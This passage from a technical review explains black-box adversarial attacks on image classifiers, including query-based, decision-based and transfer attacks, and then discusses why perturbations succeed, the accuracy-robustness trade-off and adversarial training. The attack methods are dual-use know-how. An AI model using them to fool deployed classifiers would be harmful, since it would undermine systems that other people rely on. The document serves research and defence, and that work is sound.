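Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry treat gradient estimation as a regression. Each finite difference along a direction a measures the inner product a·v, where v is the gradient, so k queries give k linear equations in d unknowns, with k far below d. The natural estimate is the minimum-norm least-squares solution, and they prove that NES comes very close to it. It is therefore hard to do much better than NES without prior information about the gradient.

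Gradients of image classifiers have regularities that an attacker can exploit. Successive gradients during an attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good starting point for the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar derivatives, so an attacker can estimate one value per tile of k × k pixels and reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of k². ZOO's coarse grid also exploits this similarity between neighbouring pixels.

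With a limit of 10,000 queries on Inception-v3, NES failed on 22.2% of images in the ℓ∞ norm and needed 1,735 queries on average when it succeeded. Bandits, which uses both kinds of prior knowledge, failed on 4.6% and needed 1,117. Using only the previous gradient gave 11.6% failures and an average of 1,781 queries. This average is higher than that of NES because the averages cover only successful attacks, and the previous-gradient attack also succeeds on harder images. On the images where NES succeeded, the previous-gradient attack needed 1,214 queries on average. Query counts are censored survival times, so a mean over successes can rank two attacks in the wrong order.

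### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. Its ℓ∞ attack starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of +ε or −ε in every colour channel. At each iteration it picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε (one random sign per channel), and queries the model once. It keeps the change only if the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class has shrunk. Each square initially covers 5% of the image, and this area halves on a fixed schedule.

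The attack keeps every pixel at an end of its allowed range because the optimum for a linear model lies there, and successful perturbations of networks usually do too. It changes squares because the first layer of a convolutional network slides a small square filter over the image. Among all regions of a given area, a square (or the nearest shape to one) fits the most filter positions entirely inside it. In a test on ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels. Squares offer no such gain on tabular data, where adjacent columns need not be related.

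The attack also compares inputs that differ by 2ε over a whole patch, so it still works where gradient masking makes tiny differences useless. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, projected gradient descent with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.5, while the ℓ2 version of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point only for smooth functions without constraints, and only for a variant that draws each pixel's sign independently.

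Li and colleagues compared ZOO and Square Attack on 300 test images from each dataset, so the standard error is at most 2.9 percentage points. The table shows the accuracy after each attack.

| Iterations | MNIST, ZOO | MNIST, Square Attack | CIFAR-10, ZOO | CIFAR-10, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 99.33% | 99.33% | 93.67% | 93.67% |
| 100 | 99.33% | 73.33% | 93.67% | 84.67% |
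| 200 | 99.33% | 34.00% | 90.33% | 70.67% |
| 500 | 99.00% | 16.67% | 76.67% | 54.33% |

Square Attack wins easily, and the table probably understates its lead because it counts iterations rather than queries. Five hundred iterations of Square Attack take about 500 queries. With the batches of 128 coordinates that Chen and colleagues used, 500 iterations of ZOO would take 128,000. However, ZOO has no fixed radius, Li and colleagues state none for Square Attack, and 500 iterations is early to stop ZOO. Chen and colleagues allowed 3,000 on MNIST, for each of up to nine values of the weight c, and fooled their network on every image. The table's figures are therefore evidence of the attacks' relative speed, but not of what either can eventually achieve.

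The loss function matters as much here as it does with full access. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, observe that attacks which only lower the true class's probability waste queries drifting between wrong classes. They instead target whichever wrong class leads early on. On ResNet-50 this raised the success rate of random-search attacks by up to 27 percentage points. It did not help attacks that already used the margin loss, which is some evidence that this loss already steers an attack toward one wrong class. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, keep the greedy search but change the perturbation set, placing a few rotated rectangles that cover 1–2% of the image. They report high success with few queries.

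### When the model returns only a label

The predicted label is locally constant at almost every input, so finite differences are zero. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues instead estimated a score from the labels. They start from an image of the target class, add random noise many times, and record how often the model still predicts the target label. This frequency varies smoothly with the input, so NES can estimate its gradient while the attack moves the image closer to the original. Each evaluation of the score takes 50 queries, and each gradient estimate takes 2,500. The median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 2.7 million, and the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images. When the model also gave the probability of its top label, the median was 49,624.

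Other methods work on the decision boundary directly. Boundary Attack, by Wieland Brendel and colleagues (2018), also starts from an input that already has a wrong label, usually far from x. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a Gaussian vector and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from x.
2. Project the new point onto the sphere around x, so that the distance does not change.
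3. Move slightly towards x.
4. Query the label, and keep the new point only if the label is still wrong.

This is rejection sampling along the boundary. The current point is always adversarial and its distance to x never grows, so the attacker can stop at any time with a valid example. Its weakness is that a rejected proposal gives no information about where to look next. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) attributes the method's very low query efficiency to this blind search.

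OPT, by Minhao Cheng and colleagues (2019), turns labels into a continuous quantity. For a direction θ, let λ(θ) be the distance from x to the nearest wrong label along θ:

$$\lambda(\theta)=\min\{\lambda>0:\ c(x+\lambda\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert)\neq y\}.$$

The attacker can find λ(θ) by binary search, which takes about ten queries to locate it within a thousandth of the initial interval. Minimising λ over θ gives the smallest ℓ2 perturbation, and since λ usually varies smoothly, random-direction gradient estimates work again. In the three-coordinate example, λ is 0.55 along the negative first axis and reaches its minimum of 0.480 in the direction −w, the same ℓ2 distance the Carlini-Wagner attack found. The formulation does not require the model to be smooth, so it also works for tree ensembles.

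Sign-OPT, from 2020, saves most of the binary searches. To learn whether a nearby direction θ′ is better than θ, the attacker queries the point at distance λ(θ) along θ′. If the label there is wrong, the boundary is closer along θ′. A single query thus gives the sign of a directional derivative, and signs are enough, because for a standard normal u

$$E\big[\mathrm{sign}(v\cdot u)\,u\big]=\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

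This follows from splitting u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it. The sign depends only on the first part, and the second averages to zero. Without the magnitudes, the attacker needs π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many directions for the same accuracy when d is large, a loss familiar from the sign test. If a binary search takes ten queries, Sign-OPT still needs only about a sixth as many queries per gradient.

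HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright (2019), applies the same identity at a point x_t on the boundary. It queries x_t + hu for many random u, weights each u by +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and averages the results. Near x_t the boundary is almost a plane, so the average points along its normal, towards the wrong side. The attack takes a step in that direction, then returns to the boundary by binary search along the line towards x.

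On both datasets in Li and colleagues' comparison, OPT needed far fewer queries than Boundary Attack to reach the same distance, and Sign-OPT needed even fewer. Cheng and Cho-Jui Hsieh, who co-wrote the review, also designed OPT. The comparison did not include HopSkipJump.

For the ℓ∞ norm, RayS (2020) searches only over sign vectors. *GuidedRay* (2026) describes the attack as flipping the signs of a block of coordinates, keeping the flip if the boundary gets closer, and moving on to smaller blocks. RayS is similar to Square Attack. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds acceleration techniques from optimisation to the search over continuous directions, and can also use a substitute model.

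### Borrowing another model's gradient

A substitute model is a model the attacker trains on similar data or on labels obtained from the target. The attacker has full access to the substitute, uses it to compute adversarial examples, and submits them to the target. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues fooled commercial classifiers this way in 2017.

The linear case shows why this can work. Two logistic regressions fitted to different samples from the same population estimate the same weights, so the signs of their estimates mostly agree, especially for large weights. Suppose the true weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and the attacker's substitute has (1.6, −0.7, −0.2). The sign step moves the third coordinate the wrong way and lowers the true margin by 2.5ε instead of 3.5ε. The attacker then needs a radius of 0.44 to change the label, compared with 0.314 for the exact attack. Networks have no such guarantee,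 but models with quite different architectures often share adversarial examples if their training data are similar.

Transfer is much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Chen and colleagues built a substitute from 150 held-out images and gave it the same architecture as the target, which favours the attacker. With the fast gradient sign method, 76.1% of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 transferred but only 11.48% of targeted ones. ZOO, which queries the target itself, succeeded in 100% of untargeted attacks and 96.8% of targeted ones. Yanpei Liu and colleagues improved targeted transfer by attacking several substitutes at once, and 18% of their targeted examples worked on a commercial classifier without any queries to it.

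Attackers can combine the two approaches by using the substitute's gradient as a prior guess and correcting it with queries. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes several such hybrids. One, CGAttack, learns a distribution of perturbations on substitutes, transfers some of that distribution's parameters, and updates the rest with queries to the target. These attacks reportedly need fewer queries, but as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, the count leaves out the computation needed to train the substitute, which is large for ImageNet.

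### How few queries could suffice

A statistician would probably think of Bayesian optimisation here, which fits a Gaussian process to the answers so far and puts the next query where the expected improvement is largest. But a few hundred points give little information about a function of thousands of pixels unless the attacker first restricts the search to a small subspace. Andriushchenko and colleagues judge these methods competitive only when very few queries are allowed, and in their own comparison Square Attack did better even within the first 200 queries. A 2024 attack called QE-DBA applies Bayesian optimisation to label access, using it to explore the perturbation space. Nobody has yet found the optimal sequential design.

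*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies lower bounds on the number of queries an attack needs. It defines a perfect adversary as an algorithm that, given n points and query access, finds an adversarial example for every point that has one. The adversary's query complexity is the number of queries it needs as a function of n. If a perfect adversary exists that chooses all its queries in advance and needs few of them, then robust learning is possible from a small sample, so ease of attack can also help the defender.

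*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, in terms of the entropy of the decision boundaries that a learning algorithm can produce. A simple counting argument illustrates this kind of bound. Suppose the attacker knows the algorithm but not the fitted two-class model, and no single perturbed input fools more than a share s of the models that training might have produced. With q label queries, the attacker can receive at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can end up submitting at most 2^q different inputs. The chance of success is therefore at most 2^q s, and an even chance requires q ≥ log₂(1/s) − 1.

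If s were one in a million, this would require 19 queries, far fewer than the thousands that label-access attacks use. For ordinary networks, s is probably much larger. A perturbation that transfers fools many of the models that training might have produced, so the success of substitute models suggests that for many inputs s is large and the bound is almost uninformative. For the bound to offer protection, a defender needs a training procedure whose fitted models make different mistakes from run to run.

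## Why small perturbations succeed and whether resisting them costs accuracy

Separately trained networks often make the same mistake on the same perturbed image, yet random noise of the same size usually does little harm. An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for both facts. Researchers have looked for the cause in the shape of the fitted function, in the geometry of high-dimensional space, in regions without training data, and in the data themselves. The cause affects whether a defence must reduce accuracy. If the problem is a defect of fitting, a better method might repair it with no loss of accuracy, but if the classifier relies on real patterns that are easily disturbed, it loses accuracy when it gives them up.

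### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of small perturbations to linearity. If a model's score is w·x, an attacker who moves every coordinate by ε can change the score by ε‖w‖₁. If the coordinates move by the same amount but with random signs, the change in score has a standard deviation of only ε‖w‖₂. When all d weights have equal size, the attack changes the score by √d times that standard deviation, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values. A network that is roughly linear around x would therefore withstand random noise and still be easy to attack.

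The earlier CIFAR-10 experiments support this only in part. At a radius of 0.03, nearly half the images had adversarial examples that a single sign step missed but the iterated attack found. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) adds that less linear classifiers have not turned out more robust. Linearity also doesn't explain why a fitted model spreads its weight over so many coordinates. A rule that uses one strong coordinate is just as linear, but a small perturbation hardly affects it.

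### High-dimensional geometry

In high dimensions, most of the volume of a sphere or cube lies close to the boundary of any set that occupies a sizeable fraction of that volume, a property called concentration of measure. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied its effect on an artificial problem. Inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere an input is on. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack still found errors at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

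The group proved a bound that links the error rate to the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Suppose the classifier errs on a share q of the inner sphere. Of all error sets with that share, a cap around one pole is on average the farthest from a random point. One coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is approximately N(0, 1/n), so the cap begins at height Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√n, which is also roughly the average distance to it. With n = 500 and q = 1%, this distance is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. Doubling it would require reducing the error rate to about one in 600,000.

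The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors. On the spheres, a threshold of 1.15 on the norm classifies every point correctly and withstands any ℓ2 change below 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a nearly perfect robust classifier for this problem. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues found that training could reach a perfect solution if the architecture suited the task. A network with squared activations, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, learned to classify without error from 50 million points. Trained on one million points, it got 325 of the 500 axes wrong, but its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰ because the mistakes on different axes cancel for a typical input.

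Images are usually modelled as points in a cube, with each pixel between 0 and 1. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that most members of a class have an adversarial example nearby, provided the class distribution is not too concentrated. For example, suppose inputs are uniform on the cube and a rule classifies them by whether the average pixel exceeds ½. The ℓ2 distance from an input to the boundary is |Σ(x_j − ½)|/√d, and its signed version has a standard deviation of 0.29 whatever the number of pixels d. About 95% of inputs therefore lie within 0.57 of the boundary, while two random inputs with 3,072 coordinates are typically 22.6 apart.

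The result depends on the norm. If the rule uses only the first pixel, an ℓ∞ attack with radius 0.01 can change the label of 2% of inputs. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* accordingly finds much weaker ℓ∞ guarantees on the cube than on the sphere.

The result depends even more on the density condition. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the theorem that the probability that an input is misclassified or has an adversarial example tends to 1 as the dimension grows, if the density of its class stays bounded. But a class spread evenly over 90% of each pixel's range has a density of 0.9⁻³⁰⁷², more than 10¹⁴⁰, so the theorem guarantees nothing at small radii. Real images probably occupy a far smaller part of the cube. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry and does not conclude that robust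 image classification is impossible.

On MNIST, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a random image. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance from a random image to the nearest error was only 1.3, so the network could have been far more robust within the limits set by geometry. Adversarial training, which fits a model to perturbed inputs, produces fairly robust classifiers on standard datasets, so concentration of measure cannot fully explain why small perturbations succeed.

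### On and off the data manifold

Another explanation is that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the thin set near which real inputs lie. Training constrains a model very little away from the data, so its decision boundary can pass close to real inputs without raising the test error. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin (2016) described this as a tilted boundary and suggested that it comes from overfitting, which regularisation might correct.

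The manifold is known exactly for the concentric spheres. The attack by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues projected each step back onto the sphere, so every misclassified point it found was on the manifold and still belonged to its original class. This rules out the off-manifold account for that dataset. The account is harder to test directly on natural images, because nobody knows their manifold. But it implies that adversarial perturbations carry no useful information about the classes, and an experiment on relabelled images contradicts that.

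### Features that predict well and break easily

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a model in which vulnerability comes from the data. For example, the data might have 10,000 independent features, each distributed as N(0.03, 1) when Y = +1 and N(−0.03, 1) when Y = −1. The sign of a single feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean ±0.03 and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign is correct with probability Φ(3) = 99.87%.

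An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06 moves every feature by 6% of its standard deviation towards the wrong class. This shifts the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to Φ(−3) = 0.13%. At radius ε, the accuracy is Φ(100(0.03 − ε)), which is 97.7% for ε = 0.01 and 50% for ε = 0.03. If each feature instead moves by 0.06 in a random direction, the accuracy stays at 99.86%.

This model reproduces both facts to be explained. Random noise averages out across the features, while a small shift coordinated across them adds up. Because the data determine the linear function's weights, any classifier fitted to a large sample will put weight on the same weak features, so the same shift will fool all such classifiers.

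Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues turned the idea into a general definition. They call a feature f, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, useful if E[Y f(X)] is positive, and robustly useful if the expectation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of each input. The average above, once scaled, has a correlation of 0.95 with the label, and the attack changes this to −0.95, so it is a useful but non-robust feature.

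To find out whether image classifiers use such features, the group trained networks on images with the wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use projected gradient descent within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to make the network predict it.
3. Give the altered image the target class as its label. An altered dog that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat".
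4. Train a new network on these pairs alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

With random target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training images was almost unrelated to their labels, so most of what the network learned must have come from the perturbations. In a second version, each class had a fixed target, the next class in the list. A network that learned from visible content would get nearly every test image wrong, but accuracy was 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed targets.

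As a control, the group repeated the procedure with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. The useful signal therefore depends on attacking an ordinary network.

In a companion experiment, the group tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from another image chosen at random and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as the training image. They then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way. The table shows its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, with attacks in the ℓ2 norm.

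| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, altered images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

An ordinary training procedure produced a partly robust classifier when only the training images were changed. Those changes relied on a network that had already undergone adversarial training, so the method doesn't replace such training.

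Several replies narrow the claim. Gabriel Goh pointed out that perturbations might also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class, which could account for some of the 63.3%. He found that this effect was small, and it cannot explain the result with fixed targets, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples.

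*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls adversarial examples of Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of fitted weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the geometric argument to networks with random weights, which have learned no features. The relabelling experiment is still the most direct evidence about trained image classifiers, and it explains transfer best. Among five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled images were more vulnerable to examples computed on the original network. Bugs peculiar to one set of weights would differ between training runs, so a defender could hope to average them out, but averaging would not help against features that every run learns.

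### When robustness must cost accuracy

If part of a classifier's accuracy comes from non-robust features, a robust classifier has to do without them. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this can carry an unavoidable cost. They add to the 10,000 weak features one strong feature, which equals Y with probability p = 0.95 and −Y otherwise. The attacker again has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of 1 − δ then has a robust accuracy of at most

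$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta .$$

At 99% standard accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%, and at 96% it cannot exceed 76%.

The proof compares two kinds of input. The first is a positive input whose strong feature is correct and whose weak features the attacker has shifted by −0.06. It has the same distribution as the second, an unaltered negative input whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier therefore mislabels the second kind as often as it labels the first kind correctly. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked positives and the second 5% of unaltered negatives, so each percentage point of standard error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

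The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack, as long as ε < 1. In this model, robustness lowers standard accuracy by almost five points, and more data does not reduce the loss. The group found a similar pattern in real datasets. With few training images, especially on MNIST, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, much as regularisation does. With more images, the adversarially trained models had lower standard accuracy than the ordinary ones.

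Gaussian classes with unequal variances give a milder trade-off. Let both classes be equally common, with distributions N(μ, Σ) and N(−μ, Σ). The best rule without an attack is the sign of w·x with w = Σ⁻¹μ, Fisher's linear discriminant. Against an ℓ2 attacker with radius ε < ‖μ‖₂, the best weights are

$$w = (\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau \text{ solves } \ \tau\,\lVert(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\rVert_2=\varepsilon .$$

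This is a ridge penalty whose strength depends on the attack radius. Fisher's rule puts large weights on directions with little variance, where a short ℓ2 step can change the score the most, and the penalty shrinks those weights. If Σ is a multiple of the identity, the penalty rescales w without changing its direction, so the same rule is best with and without an attack.

Unequal class sizes can also create a conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives optimal robust rules for Gaussian problems with two and three classes, and finds trade-offs that grow with class imbalance. The one-dimensional case shows why. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) shows that an attack has the same effect on a linear rule as moving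 the class means closer together. The closer the means are, the further the best threshold moves into the smaller class.

The table gives an example of each case. In the first, μ = (2, 0.3), the variances are 1 and 0.01, and the ℓ2 radius is 0.3. In the second, the classes are N(+1, 1) and N(−1, 1), 90% of inputs come from the positive class, and the radius is 0.5.

| Case | Rule | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
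|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal variances | best without attack | 99.98% | 86.5% |
| Unequal variances | best under attack | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| Unequal class sizes | best without attack | 93.0% | 87.8% |
| Unequal class sizes | best under attack | 91.1% | 90.1% |

In the second case, most of the harm from resisting attacks doesn't show up in overall accuracy. Choosing the best rule under attack moves the threshold from −1.10 to −2.20, which raises the share of the negative class misclassified without any attack from 54% to 88%. If the classes were equally common, both thresholds would be 0 and there would be no trade-off.

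Kumano's October 2026 preprint, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, extends the Gaussian result to transformers. Kumano trains one model on many classification tasks. For a new task, the model receives unaltered labelled examples in its prompt and must classify a perturbed input without updating its parameters. With enough tasks and examples, an adversarially trained model reaches the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve on the new task. A model trained in the ordinary way generally doesn't, even with unlimited data.

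Whether standard accuracy falls depends on r, the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ in whose eigenspaces μ has a component. Robustness doesn't reduce standard accuracy if r = 1, but if r ≥ 2 and ε > 0, standard accuracy falls by a fixed amount, even with infinitely many tasks and examples. The unequal-variance example has r = 2. The theorem requires equally common classes, an attack radius below ‖μ‖₂, at least r layers, and attention without the usual softmax. All tasks share the same μ and Σ up to a rotation, so the model must recover the ridge rule above and has the same trade-off as that rule.

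Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with softmax on two-class image tasks, with five runs each. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%, while standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop of less than one standard deviation across runs. Kumano discloses that generative AI supplied critical parts of the proofs and reports checking them independently.

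### When it need not

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that robustness need not reduce accuracy when classes are separated. Suppose any two inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart, and a classifier assigns each point to the class with the nearest possible input. An input perturbed by at most ε is within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other, so this classifier has zero standard and adversarial risk. The model of Tsipras and colleagues violates the separation assumption. Its weak features are normally distributed and can take any value in either class, so a positive input whose strong feature is correct can lie arbitrarily close to a negative input whose strong feature is wrong.

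People seem to recognise objects accurately despite small perturbations, which suggests that images are closer to the separated case. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because models use patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may depend on non-robust features and lose accuracy without them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one, so the fragility comes from the fitting method.

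Comparing existing models cannot show whether robustness must reduce accuracy. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones. This finding describes models built by 2018, and a better method could still improve both accuracy and robustness. Training methods such as TRADES let the analyst choose how much accuracy to trade for robustness, but their results don't establish the best achievable combination either.

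Distances in a dataset also can't show whether the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is avoidable. In the model with 10,000 weak features, two random inputs from opposite classes are typically about 5.6 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly fifty times 2ε. Almost any sample of realistic size would look perfectly separated, even though the trade-off is unavoidable in this model. The argument from separation requires all the inputs that could occur to be separated, and a finite sample in high dimensions can't establish that.

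Low-dimensional structure can also allow a classifier to be nearly optimal for both standard and robust accuracy, as Adel Javanmard and Mohammad Mehrabi (2024) showed, according to Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. (For smooth regression functions, Zhang, Peng and Yang derive an explicit trade-off curve.) As an extreme example, suppose all 10,000 features are copies of one hidden variable with class means ±3 and variance 1. The sign of their average is again correct 99.87% of the time, but an ℓ∞ shift of 0.06 lowers this only to Φ(2.94) = 99.84%. Each feature is as informative as the whole set, so the attacker has to overcome a mean of 3 in every coordinate, compared with 0.03 in the first model.

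## Training a classifier on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training makes the attacker's search part of fitting the model. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues mixed one-step adversarial examples into the training data. Mądry and colleagues then made the adversarial risk itself the objective:

$$\min_\theta\; E\Big[\max_{x'\in B(X)} L(f_\theta(x'),Y)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Their CIFAR-10 network, which appeared at a 2018 conference, is the historical baseline. On the RobustBench leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255, it has a standard accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. An ordinary network on the same list has 94.78% and 0.0%. (Robust accuracies here are accuracies under attack, and so upper bounds. Those for CIFAR-10 use radius 8/255 unless the text gives another.)

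### The training loop

One iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled training inputs.
2. Start each input at a random point of its ball and run k steps of projected gradient descent, keeping θ fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the perturbed inputs, treating those inputs as constants.
4. Update θ with this gradient, discard the perturbed inputs, and draw the next batch.

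The attack has to run again for every batch because each update moves the decision boundary. The updated model may correctly classify adversarial examples generated against an earlier version.

Step 3 seems to leave something out, since the worst-case input itself depends on θ. Danskin's theorem explains why this doesn't matter. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of L(f_θ(x′), y) over the ball. If a single point x* attains the maximum and the loss has a continuous gradient in θ, then

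$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x^*),y).$$

A small change in θ also moves x*, but this has no first-order effect on the loss, because x* already maximises the loss over the ball. Statisticians use the same fact when they differentiate a profile likelihood while holding the nuisance parameter at its maximising value.

The formula holds for logistic regression. Differentiating the worst-case loss log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)) with respect to w gives −σ(ε‖w‖₁ − m)(yx − ε sign(w)). The factor yx − ε sign(w) equals yx′, where x′ is the attacked input, so this is the ordinary logistic gradient at x′. In the three-coordinate example with radius 0.1, one update with learning rate 1 raises the attacked margin from 0.75 to 0.91, compared with 0.88 for an update that uses the gradient at the unaltered input.

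Where a weight is zero, both signs of the perturbation maximise the loss equally, and the worst-case loss has a kink, like the lasso penalty. The gradient computed with either sign then gives the slope on only one side of the kink.

A more serious problem arises when the attack misses the maximum. The loss at the points it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so reducing it need not reduce the worst-case loss. Training can lower the loss at these points by making the network robust or by changing the shape of the loss surface so that the attack fails. The second outcome is called gradient masking, and a weak inner attack makes it much more likely.

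### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues derived their TRADES objective from the identity that splits the adversarial risk into the standard risk and the boundary term. Whenever an input counts towards the boundary term, the model gives X and some x′ in its ball different labels. Dropping the condition that X is correctly classified therefore gives an upper bound:

$$R_\varepsilon(c)\le P\big(c(X)\ne Y\big)+P\big(\text{some } x'\in B(X) \text{ has } c(x')\ne c(X)\big).$$

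For the rule sign(x) in the one-dimensional Gaussian example with radius 0.5, the last probability is 24.2% and the boundary term is 15.0%. The difference comes from inputs that the rule gets wrong but a perturbation could correct.

Neither probability has a useful gradient, so TRADES replaces each with a smooth loss. The first becomes cross-entropy. The second becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted class probabilities at X and at x′:

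$$\min_\theta\; E\Big[L(f_\theta(X),Y)+\beta\max_{x'\in B(X)}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(X)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The inner attack now searches for the input whose prediction differs most from the prediction at X. It can't start at X, because the divergence and its gradient are zero there. The second term contains no label, so an analyst can also apply it to unlabelled inputs.

In the original identity both terms have weight 1. The smooth version needs a weight β because its two losses are not on the same scale as the probabilities they replace, and because the analyst may value standard accuracy and stability differently. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training. A very large β favours a model that gives every input the same scores, which an attacker cannot change but which are useless for classification.

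In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues varied β for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Accuracy | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Under AutoAttack | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

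Raising β across this range lowers standard accuracy by about two points and doesn't improve robustness. The robust accuracies differ by at most 0.62 points, not much more than the standard error of a single accuracy on 10,000 test images (0.45 points), so the table doesn't show which β is best. For WideResNets, the convolutional networks that dominate the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that found β = 5 best.

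### The cost of the inner attack

Each inner step takes one forward and one backward pass, so by a simple count an iteration with k steps takes k + 1 times as much compute as an ordinary one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the usual ten steps at nine times the ordinary compute. The attack can skip the gradients for the parameters, which reduces the compute per pass. Their ten steps of size 2/255 together cover 20/255, enough to cross a ball 16/255 wide. On ImageNet, where each pass takes more compute, three steps are common. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes the added compute as an obstacle to larger models.

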